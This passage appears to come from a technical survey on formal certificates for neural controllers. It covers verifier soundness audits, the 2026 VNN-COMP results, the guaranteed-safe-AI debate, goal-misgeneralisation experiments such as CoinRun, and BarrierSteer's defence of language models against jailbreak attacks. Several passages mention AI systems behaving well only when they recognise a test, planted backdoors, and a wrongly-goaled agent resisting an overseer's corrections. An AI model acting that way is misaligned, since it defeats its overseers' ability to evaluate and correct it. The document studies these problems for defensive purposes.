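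The other is a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab. Li and colleagues tested the policies released with it, and none of them output the right action at the target. For the double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, the right action is zero but the policy outputs 0.3733, so a mass at rest on its target would start to move away.

A verifier can miss this kind of mistake because it usually leaves out a neighbourhood of the target. Suppose the policy in the one-variable example is u = −2x + 0.03 instead of u = −2x. The closed loop becomes

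x′ = −x + x³ + 0.03

and the state comes to rest at about 0.03. With V = x², V rises between 0 and 0.03, but it falls at every state between 0.05 and 0.98 and between −0.98 and −0.05. A check that leaves out all states within 0.05 of zero therefore succeeds, although no trajectory converges to zero.

Li and colleagues conclude that the convergence guarantees claimed for both methods are unsound. They are right about convergence to the target itself, which the checks don't prove. But in the example, the check still proves that the state ends up within 0.05 of zero, which would be enough for many machines.

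The remedy is simple. Yang and colleagues define the policy as

π(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*

clipped to the plant's limits, where φ is the neural network and x* is the target. At the target the first two terms cancel and leave u*, whatever the network's weights are.

In both audits, people drew conclusions that the software had not checked. A proof assistant such as Lean could catch such mistakes if someone stated the whole convergence theorem in it, from the equations to the claim about trajectories. The proof would then have to establish that the target is an equilibrium, and checking the decrease condition on 53% of the box would not prove it for the rest.

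### Rounding

Lyapunov's theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number carries about seven significant digits. If V rises from 1 to 1.00000001 in one step, both values round to 1, so a 32-bit check detects no rise and passes the claim that V never increases. At that growth rate, V would double after about 69 million steps, or 19 hours for a controller that acts 1,000 times a second.

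Requiring a clear margin removes most of the danger from rounding errors. If the errors in a bound add up to at most 10⁻⁶ and the program requires V to fall by 10⁻⁵, the conclusion is safe. But close to the target V barely changes, so it cannot meet any fixed margin there. A stricter method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. This makes the bounds slightly looser and the program slower. PyRAT's developers state that their verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not make this claim for graphics processors, which most of the fastest verifiers use.

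Rounding also changes the policy. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Two chips that add up a network's terms in different orders can therefore produce different actions from the same weights. The certificate typically describes a third policy, computed in exact arithmetic. The differences are usually tiny, and a robust certificate can treat them as a disturbance, but only if someone has bounded them.

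### How the 2026 competition tested verifiers

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a verifier's answers. Earlier editions of the VNN-COMP competition accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Suppose a network computes y = 0.99995x, and the property is that y stays below 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1 counts as a counterexample because y is then within 0.0001 of the limit. The judges would have to accept one verifier's proof of the property and another's counterexample to it.

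Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers changed this for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can show that another program's proof is wrong. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the program still gets full points, but its counterexample does not count against any other program's proof. Because the fixed software also rounds, verdicts in borderline cases are repeatable but not mathematically certain.

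One of the 2026 benchmarks tests soundness directly, using 60 problems on two networks. Some of the problems have planted violations like those of Zhou and colleagues. The results include seven programs.

| Program | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
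| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples only by gradient methods, and it found none of the planted violations. It did not wrongly report those properties as proved, because it returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, settled 59 of the 60 problems. It received one penalty on this benchmark, its only one in the competition's main track, where it solved 3,164 problems.

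The competition penalises both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, and its results do not separate the two. Agate, a newcomer, collected 955 penalties in the main track, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT's eight penalties are therefore a reason to examine its answers, but they do not show that it produced eight false proofs.

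Few penalties are even weaker evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, improves on the most extreme ones by local search, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 of them and gave it only two penalties in the main track. On two benchmarks it solved every problem without a penalty.

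This can happen because the organisers do not usually know the right answer. A program loses points for a wrong proof only if a competitor produces a valid counterexample. On the benchmark of vision transformers, a kind of image classifier, the program ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next best program proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which a gradient search found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may all be correct, but a program that reported every property as holding without analysing the networks would have received the same score.

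Ladner and colleagues suggest that in later years the organisers could score programs against known answers where a benchmark has them. In the longer term, they want each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such a checker would expose bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. It would not have exposed the mistake in the PVTOL domain, because it would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

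### Evidence from flight

Yang et al. and Li et al. tested their policies in simulation. Their simulators use the same equations as their proofs, so an error in those equations can show up only in tests on a physical machine.

The F/A-18 Hornet fighter provides one of the clearest cases in which a region-of-attraction analysis can be compared with flight. With its original flight control law, the aircraft could enter an out-of-control motion that pilots called the falling leaf, and several aircraft were lost to it. The US Navy and Boeing redesigned the control law, and the new version suppressed the motion in flight tests with aggressive manoeuvres. In work published in 2011, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas asked whether mathematical analysis could have predicted the difference. They found a marginal improvement using standard linear analysis, which describes only small deviations from steady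 flight, but a substantial improvement when they estimated the region of attraction.

Neither control law was a neural network, and the proofs covered only a simplified polynomial model of the aircraft. Flight tests established that the real aircraft recovered. The analysts also knew which control law had worked before they compared the two. Still, the case supports the claim that a nonlinear certificate for an approximate model can reveal a danger that linear methods nearly miss.

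In 2019, Guanya Shi, Xichen Shi and colleagues at Caltech presented the *Neural Lander*, an early flight test of a controller that included a neural network. The airflow from a small drone's rotors changes close to the ground, which makes precise landing difficult. The team trained a network on flight data to predict the resulting forces, and the controller used the predictions to cancel them. The drone landed more accurately than it did with a conventional controller.

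The drone's controller came with a proof that the tracking error shrinks to within a certain distance of zero. That distance depends on the network's largest prediction error, and the proof assumes a limit on this error. No finite number of flights can establish such a limit for every condition the drone might meet, so here too the theorem covers a model and an assumption about how far reality departs from it.

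### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from machines to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and the *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In a Lyapunov certificate, the plant's equations are the world model, and convergence from a stated region is the specification.

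Under the framework, a guarantee can be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as computing power increases. The world model can be a range of models with probabilities attached. The requirements for coverage are stricter. The world model should include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen.

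Dalrymple and colleagues base much of their case for the framework on the limits of testing. They write that OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. An AI system that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

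Conditions can also change after a test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. (Even this is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure.) But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer apply.

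They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, since bridge engineers use approximate models, test their materials, and build in large safety margins because they expect the models to be somewhat wrong.

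Another of their examples shows how much a calculated guarantee can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. If two components each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in a million uses. That arithmetic is correct, but if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both components, such as fog that blinds two sensors, the rate of joint failure rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times as high.

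The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.

### From the model to the machine

Critics of the framework object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to engineered machines. A proof that a spacecraft's software has no bugs does not show that its parachute will open. In their view, a proof can at most guarantee something about a rough approximation of a physical system, and calling this a guarantee of safety invites false confidence.

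The objection is correct about what a proof establishes by itself, but a proof about a model can apply to a machine if the model allows for everything the machine does. In the one-variable example, the certificate for disturbances of up to 0.2 applies to a real plant if, at every state in the region, the plant's real rate of change differs from the model's by at most 0.2. No program, including the verifier, can establish this, so someone has to measure it.

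The framework therefore still depends on testing. If 1,000 measurements in randomly chosen conditions all stay within 0.2, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of such conditions exceed 0.2. This statistical bound is far weaker than the theorem it supports, and the overall guarantee is no stronger than the bound. The bound also fails if conditions change after the measurements, a weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues find in ordinary tests.

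The framework still has the advantage of moving the testing from the AI system to the plant. This helps because a trained policy might recognise a test and behave differently, whereas air and electric motors do not. If the verifier has proved that the policy works under every disturbance within the bound, engineers only need to measure how large the disturbances are, instead of testing how the policy behaves. The advantage shrinks when the world model includes people, because they adapt. The drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars would undermine a world model just as they undermine a road test.

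Critics also object that a prediction needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and that such data are often impossible to collect. This is a serious problem for a simulation that tracks one exact trajectory. It matters less for a region of attraction, because the certificate requires only that the starting state lie somewhere inside the region. The lidar proof by Yang and colleagues, for instance, allows for an error in the initial state estimate. One still needs to know that every relevant variable is within its limits, including any that are not measured.

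### How narrow a specification has to be

The critics' other main objection is about complexity. They argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what it does inside a human body over several years, which biologists are far from being able to do. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone would likewise require predicting who reads it and what they do next.

Defenders of the framework reply that they don't need the proposal being criticised and can pursue a more modest aim, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This requires a proof about the software that compares orders with the list, and protection against tampering, but no simulation of a body. Defenders also complain that critics attribute the boldest claims about provable safety to every researcher in the area.

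The reply succeeds, but the narrower statement is much easier to prove because it covers much less. A new pathogen not on the list passes the check, just as a barrier certificate does not cover a hazard that the designers left out of the unsafe set. The two sides are therefore partly defending different claims. Proofs about narrow mechanisms are feasible, and the critics offer few arguments against them. A proof that an AI system causes no harm by any route would need a world model that nobody has, and the examples of narrow mechanisms are not progress toward one.

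The audits show that a published claim can be wrong even when the mistake has nothing to do with the physical world, a difficulty that neither side emphasises. In the PVTOL case, the equations, the domain and the desired property were all simple mathematical objects, and the specification was one line of code, yet the published claim went beyond what the program had checked. A specification of harm would be much longer, and an error in it would be harder to notice. However, Yang and colleagues found the PVTOL mistake because the code was public and the claim was precise enough to be proved wrong, which supports Dalrymple and colleagues' call for proof certificates that others can audit.

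AI can evidently make verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition and received no penalties in its main track, was written with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Some critics doubt that progress in AI will make formal verification much easier before the dangers arrive, and they already look too pessimistic about the verifiers themselves. But this doesn't show that AI can supply the measurements that connect a model to a machine, since those take time, equipment and access to the conditions that matter.

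Engineers can keep checking that the model matches a physical machine while the machine runs. In the one-variable example, a monitor could compare the measured rate of change with −x + x³ and switch to a backup policy whenever the difference exceeds 0.2. The constant push of 0.5 considered earlier takes 4.7 units of time to drive the state from zero out of the region, so a monitor that reacts within one unit would usually be fast enough. It would have less time if the state were already near the edge, and the backup policy would need a certificate that covers the stronger push.

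## Experiments on agents that learned a different goal

A policy can pursue something its designers did not intend even when its certificate is correct and the model behind the certificate is accurate. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* if training rewarded the right thing. The agent stays capable in new situations, but its behaviour there fits a different objective that also earned reward in training.

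### CoinRun

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

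An agent that ignores the coin still hits it in many levels, because the coin happens to lie in its path. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent also dodges monsters, which could explain the difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible to its agent, which earned nearly the same reward as before.

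Adding some variety to training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agents to find coins anywhere.

The original agent may have learned to "move right", but its behaviour also fits "move to the wall at the end". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Yet its value function, which predicts future reward, was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the prediction. The policy and the value function were trained on the same reward but fitted different objectives, neither of which was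 reaching the coin. The value function also could not serve as a certificate in the new levels, because the reward it predicts falls as the agent moves past the wall.

### Other games and a language model

The table lists further cases, the first three from Langosco and colleagues and the rest from Shah and colleagues.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | cheese always in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
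| Find the yellow line in a maze | a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | chose the gem 89% of the time (102 runs) |
| Open chests with keys | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected keys it did not need |
| Collect apples, avoid monsters | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps | kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | a partner that knows the order | a partner that uses a wrong order | followed the partner |
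| Evaluate an expression (language model) | ten examples with two unknowns each | no unknowns | asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" |

In the sphere task, the agent could observe its own rewards, so it had enough information to detect that following the partner reduced them. It kept following the partner anyway and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent whose own improvement took it into states that its earlier training did not cover, without anyone changing the environment. The agent gets a reward for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. At first it is so unskilled that chopping faster always increases its reward. Once it becomes good at chopping, it clears nearly all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time, until it learns to leave some standing.

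These cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. Calling the result in the gem maze a failure also assumes that the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training established which mattered. CoinRun is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the moved coin as its example.

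### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues' figure of 2% does not hold for every task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of varied levels can fail to teach the intended goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a wrong goal require different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average score. Training never finds the exact optimum, so if it stops within ε of the best average score and α is no larger than ε, it may return that policy.

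The experiments used a mouse in three kinds of maze and varied α from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third.

Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most *regret*, meaning the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so a program that searches for high-regret levels keeps choosing those. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score for any mix of levels. Like a robust certificate, this result covers the worst case within a stated set. It applies only to levels the program can generate, and it assumes the reward is correct on all of them.

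In practice the programs only approximate this ideal. The strongest version, which computed each level's best possible score exactly, avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes at every non-zero α that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. But in the maze with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best score from experience did worse than ordinary training.

### Goals left over from earlier training

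In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when the goal changes partway through training. They trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then trained copies of those agents to reach another object. This gave 108 agents, and they tested each one on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair.

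The agents' choices were orderly enough that giving each object one score per agent predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, so it is hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will follow. Features of the first object also kept some of their value after the agent had moved on to the second.

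Brown and Young model the agent's goal as a value for each feature, and an object's value as a combination of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and the fixed level is 1. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross ½ each. A red ring is now worth ½, so further training on red rings adds ¼ to red and ¼ to ring, and leaves cross at ½. The agent therefore values a black cross more than a black ring, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

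According to the first section, a Lyapunov proof about goals would need a variable that represents the goal and a rule for how it changes. This model has both, and the proof is easy because the squared gap between the red ring's value and 1 falls throughout training. But the proof shows only that the agent comes to value red rings at 1, and infinitely many lists of values include a 1 for red rings. In the model, training moves the agent's list to the nearest of these, so the final list depends on where training started.

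The model is rough. Brown and Young fitted it to one kind of network in one kind of game, with one training run per agent. A variant that ignored the order of the training stages predicted the choices almost as well.

### Two policies with one certificate

CoinRun can be reduced to a single equation. An agent at x moves at the rate x′ = u, and the coin is at g. Throughout training, g = 1. Compare two policies:

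A: u = 1 − x

B: u = g − x

In training, the coin is at 1, and A and B both give x′ = 1 − x. They therefore produce the same trajectories and have the same certificate, V = (x − 1)². Its rate of change is −2(x − 1)², which proves convergence to 1 from every starting point. If the coin then moves to −1, B goes to −1 but A still goes to 1.

We now add g to the state, with g′ = 0 because the coin does not move by itself, and let the target set be all states with x = g. For policy B, V = (x − g)² changes at the rate −2(x − g)², so B reaches the coin wherever it is. For policy A, the same V changes at the rate 2(x − g)(1 − x), which is positive whenever x is between g and 1. No other V can certify that A reaches the coin, because A's trajectories end at x = 1, which is outside the target set unless g = 1.

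If a designer's specification lets g vary as part of the perturbation set but leaves the target at x = 1, the proof will favour the wrong policy, because A converges to 1 wherever the coin is, while B ends up as far from 1 as the coin is.

The range of g also matters. If the target set is every x within 0.1 of the coin and g varies only between 0.95 and 1.05, A passes because it always ends within 0.05 of the coin. If g varies from 0 to 1, A fails, but a policy that heads for the larger of g and 0 passes, even though it misses a coin at −1.

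A certificate can therefore expose a wrong goal only along variables that its state, target set and perturbation set include, and only over the range they allow. You also can't tell from the equations which policy has the wrong goal, because that depends on what the designers wanted. In the first section's marker example, the faulty policy followed the movable object, whereas here the faulty policy ignores it.

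### Adding the missing variables

Designers who know that the coin can move can add its position to the model. This fix has limits, but it fully solves the problem in the one-variable example. The policy must also be able to observe the coin, or no policy could pass.

Each added variable makes verification harder. If the running time of the 8.9-hour lidar proof grew twentyfold per variable, like the grid in the earlier calculation, the proof would take about a week with one extra variable and about five months with two. A change of variables can sometimes prevent this growth. Policy B depends only on the distance e = x − g, which obeys e′ = −e, so the enlarged problem still has only one variable. But this simplification requires the policy to respond only to that distance, which is in doubt for a trained network.

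The agents in these experiments also act on images. Brown and Young's agents receive 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels, or 49,152 numbers, and have 4.8 million parameters. Modelling how the game draws each image could keep the state small, but the verifier would then have to bound both the drawing program and the network.

Foreseeing which variables matter is a harder problem than computing time. The coin's position is an obvious variable in hindsight, but separating "move right" from "move to the wall" required someone to think of a wall that the character could walk through. Shah and colleagues list features of the real world that stay fixed while a system trains, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before COVID-19 and keeps booking restaurants when she wants video calls. A modeller would probably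 leave such features out because they had never varied, which is also why training does not cover them.

Software can find some missing variables. Armstrong and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins but gave it no rewards there. The company's proprietary program then produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The two rewards agreed on the training levels but differed on the new ones, and a person could choose between them by comparing two images. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of both, with no human choice. Nobody had to specify that the coin's position mattered, but the program did need data from levels where the coin had moved.

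Designers cannot observe some variables at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to say whether code is correct, with a human engineer judging its answers. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, an agent that says whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that says what the engineer would say. Their answers differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if a training method has no rule for choosing between agents that do equally well in training, it may return either one.

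A certificate has an advantage here because a proof can include a variable that nobody can measure, as long as someone can write down how it behaves. That is feasible for a coin behind a wall, but for the code it would require a mathematical definition of "correct", which many programs lack.

### Why behaviour does not fix an objective

No amount of training data with g = 1 could have distinguished A from B. Each policy is exactly optimal for its own objective. A minimises the total over time of (x − 1)² + u², and B minimises the total over time of (x − g)² + u², which is the same objective when g = 1.

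In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the inverse of the usual question in optimal control. Instead of looking for the policy that minimises a given cost, he asked which costs a given policy minimises. There are usually many. For example, policy A also minimises

r(x)·[(x − 1)² + u²]

for any continuous positive weight r(x). The agent has to pass through every state between its start and 1, and the weight does not change the best speed at any of them. On a plane, the weight would matter, because the agent could go around the expensive states. Two costs that produce the same behaviour on a line can therefore produce different routes on a plane.

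One can also construct a cost function from any certificate. Take a discrete-time policy with a Lyapunov function V. At state x, let the cost be V(x) − V(x⁺) if the agent takes the policy's action, where x⁺ is the next state, and V(x) + 1 if it takes any other action. An agent that follows the policy from x₀ accumulates a total cost of V(x₀). An agent that first departs from the policy at state y has already accumulated V(x₀) − V(y) and then adds V(y) + 1, so its total is at least V(x₀) + 1. The policy is therefore optimal for this cost function, and every other valid V gives another such function. So one can't infer which objective the designers intended from the fact that a certified policy is optimal for some objective.

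In a founding paper on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open. They assume that the observed policy takes every optimal action at least some of the time, which rules out the zero reward if the policy ever avoids an action. One can then choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s. A reward fits the policy if every optimal action earns, on average,

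Ψ(s) − γΨ(s⁺)

where s⁺ is the next state and γ the discount factor, and every other action earns less. Even complete knowledge of an optimal policy thus leaves one free number per state, plus a free penalty for each action that the policy avoids. If one sees only the policy's trajectories, the reward in states it never visits is almost unconstrained.

This ambiguity matters only when the environment changes, because until then all these rewards make the same actions optimal. Suppose an action leads to state P or state Q with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for reaching either state, and another gives 10 for P and −10 for Q. Both average 0, so we can't tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. If the action later always leads to P, it is worth 0 under the first function and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics change,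 data of this kind don't constrain the average reward at all, provided that rewards can depend on the next state.

Behaviour is still useful evidence about an agent's objective, despite these theorems. Observing an agent in several environments rules out more objectives than observing it in one, and moving the coin ruled out some objectives in this way. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming that a model of the world guides it. Brown and Young's agents were fairly predictable in practice, because networks of the same kind tend to learn the same features first. That regularity comes from the training method, and a Lyapunov certificate contains no information about it.

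### A large region around the wrong goal

Policy A's certificate covers every starting state, so the agent returns to 1 after any temporary push. To hold it at −1, an overseer has to apply a steady push of −2, or −20 if the policy were u = 10(1 − x). Under a robust certificate, the overseer's correction counts as a disturbance, so any correction within the perturbation set is guaranteed to fail.

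A policy with a small region of attraction would be easier to push off course, though it might end up somewhere worse. Shah and colleagues' sphere experiment suggests that acting incompetently can do less harm than competently pursuing the wrong goal. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns about 0 or 1 in that game, whereas following the misleading partner earned large negative rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that making an agent's capabilities more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse.

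A large certified region is therefore an advantage only if the goal is right. Designers who are unsure of the goal can certify a way to stop the agent instead. Let s be 0 normally and 1 after a stop command, and change policy A to

u = (1 − s)(1 − x)

When s = 1, the agent stays where it is. A proof of this holds whether or not 1 is the right place to go, but it assumes that only the overseer can change s. If the agent's actions can also affect s, the model has to include that effect.

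## Attempts to apply these methods to language models

Researchers who want a certificate for a language model agent must first decide what its state is. Unlike the systems in the earlier examples, a language model that works through a task over many steps, perhaps searching the web or moving money, has no agreed list of state variables.

### What could serve as the state

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the network runs again on the longer text. The network can process only a limited stretch of recent text, called the *context*.

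A language model's context is an exact state if no outside text is added during generation. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) shows that generating text is then a Markov chain with finitely many states, so the current context alone determines the probabilities of the next one. GPT-2-small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of at most 1,024, has about 10^4,814 possible contexts. Because the number of contexts is finite, software that always picks the most probable token must eventually produce a repeating cycle, which is an attractor but is unrelated to any goal.

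The state can also be a list of numbers inside the network. For each token, the network computes *activations* at every layer, and from these it computes the "keys" and "values" it uses to process later tokens. Software usually stores the keys and values in a cache. Pakniyat proves that this cache is an exact internal state, meaning that the cache and the next token together determine the probabilities of the token after that. For GPT-2-small, the cache can hold 18.9 million numbers. One layer's activations at the latest token are only 768 numbers, and they are not a full state, because two texts can agree on all 768 but differ in the cache and continue differently.

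Activations are still attractive because they vary continuously and barrier methods need gradients, which text lacks. "Approve the payment" and "Do not approve the payment" are nearly the same string but call for opposite actions. Pakniyat points out that distances between texts, or between their numerical encodings, do not generally measure how wrong the agent is about its task. This seriously hinders verifiers that check the state space box by box, since they rely on nearby states behaving alike.

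Tools cause a different difficulty because the context is no longer the whole state. When an agent calls a tool, the model stops writing and the result enters the context all at once. That result depends on something outside the context, such as a web page or a bank account. Part of the state may also be stored in software that nobody thinks of as memory. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets a date format in a shared tool. A second agent later calls the tool, expects another format and misreads the dates, although the two agents never exchanged a message.

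The agent can also be wrong about the world. *World Model Science* (2026) compares the true world state with the one implied by an agent's history, and allows for actions that are valid when taken even though the implied state is wrong. In the three controlled environments of *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), agents generally lost track of the true state before taking their first invalid action. A certificate about the text alone could hold throughout such a failure.

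| Part of a certificate | Candidate for a language-model agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State | the context, any stored memory, and the part of the world the agent affects | nobody can list the relevant part of the world |
| Dynamics | the network, the drawing of tokens, the tools, and the people who respond | only the first two have known equations |
| Target set | outcomes the designers want, or texts they find acceptable | seldom has a formula |
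| Perturbation set | messages, documents and tool results that may enter the context | no natural measure of size |

In the one-variable example, a disturbance of at most 0.2 could move the state only gradually, but a single long message can replace most of a language model's context. An adversarial prompt is therefore more like letting the attacker freely choose the starting state than like adding a bounded disturbance.

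### BarrierSteer: a learned safe set of activations

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026) uses the activations of the twentieth layer as the state. Its method, BarrierSteer, corrects these activations while the model writes, without changing its weights.

Tran and colleagues first learn a barrier function b. They run the model on requests and responses labelled safe or unsafe and record the activations h at every token of each response. They then train a five-layer network so that b(h) is non-negative for safe responses and negative for unsafe ones. Each token gets the label of its whole response, so the harmless opening words of an unsafe response are labelled unsafe.

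The second step happens during writing. Let h₀ be the activations at the previous token and h₁ those at the current one. If b(h₁) is negative, the program looks for the step u closest to the model's own step, h₁ − h₀, that satisfies

∇b(h₁) · u + αb(h₁) ≥ 0

and replaces h₁ with h₀ + u. A formula gives u directly, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on the smallest model.

Suppose h is a single number and b = 1 − h, so values of h up to 1 are safe, and let α = 0.01. If the model moves h from 0.5 to 1.5, the correction returns it to 0.495. If h was already at 1.5 and stays there, the correction moves it only to 1.495. With α = 1, the correction would move it to 1 immediately.

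A designer can combine several barriers, for instance one for each category of harm, into

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κbₖ(h))

where κ is a positive constant. B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so when B is non-negative all the barriers are. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately for Qwen2-1.5B. The model gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time without them, 4.7% with one barrier on average, and 0.9% with all 14 combined.

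By their theorem, the correction satisfies the barrier condition for B, so the learned safe set is locally invariant and any violation outside it shrinks exponentially. The result requires a smooth barrier and activations that locally follow the rule h′ = u, where u is the corrected step.

The second assumption is weak. The step between tokens is not infinitesimal, so a condition on the slope at one point need not hold at the end of the step. A correction at layer 20 also passes only to higher layers. The next token's activations at layer 20 are computed from the layers below, so the correction can influence those activations only through the choice of token. The theorem therefore guarantees little about a whole response, and the case for BarrierSteer rests mostly on its experiments.

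The table shows how often adversarial prompts produced harmful responses with and without BarrierSteer. The first result column gives the average across nine known attack methods, and the second gives the result for an attack that adapts to the defence.

| Model | Known attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
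| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The training data came from the same nine attack methods as the test, but the harmful requests in the test were new. Training did not include the adaptive attack, so its column better indicates how well an attacker would do. On Llama2-7B, a plain safety reminder in the prompt also cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2%, but the model then refused 68% of harmless requests, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer.

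A larger α strengthens the defence but makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive rate from 25% to 3% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77%. At α = 0.01, which Tran and colleagues describe as preserving the model's usefulness, Qwen2-1.5B kept its general knowledge, but its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

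### Why the classifier limits the proof

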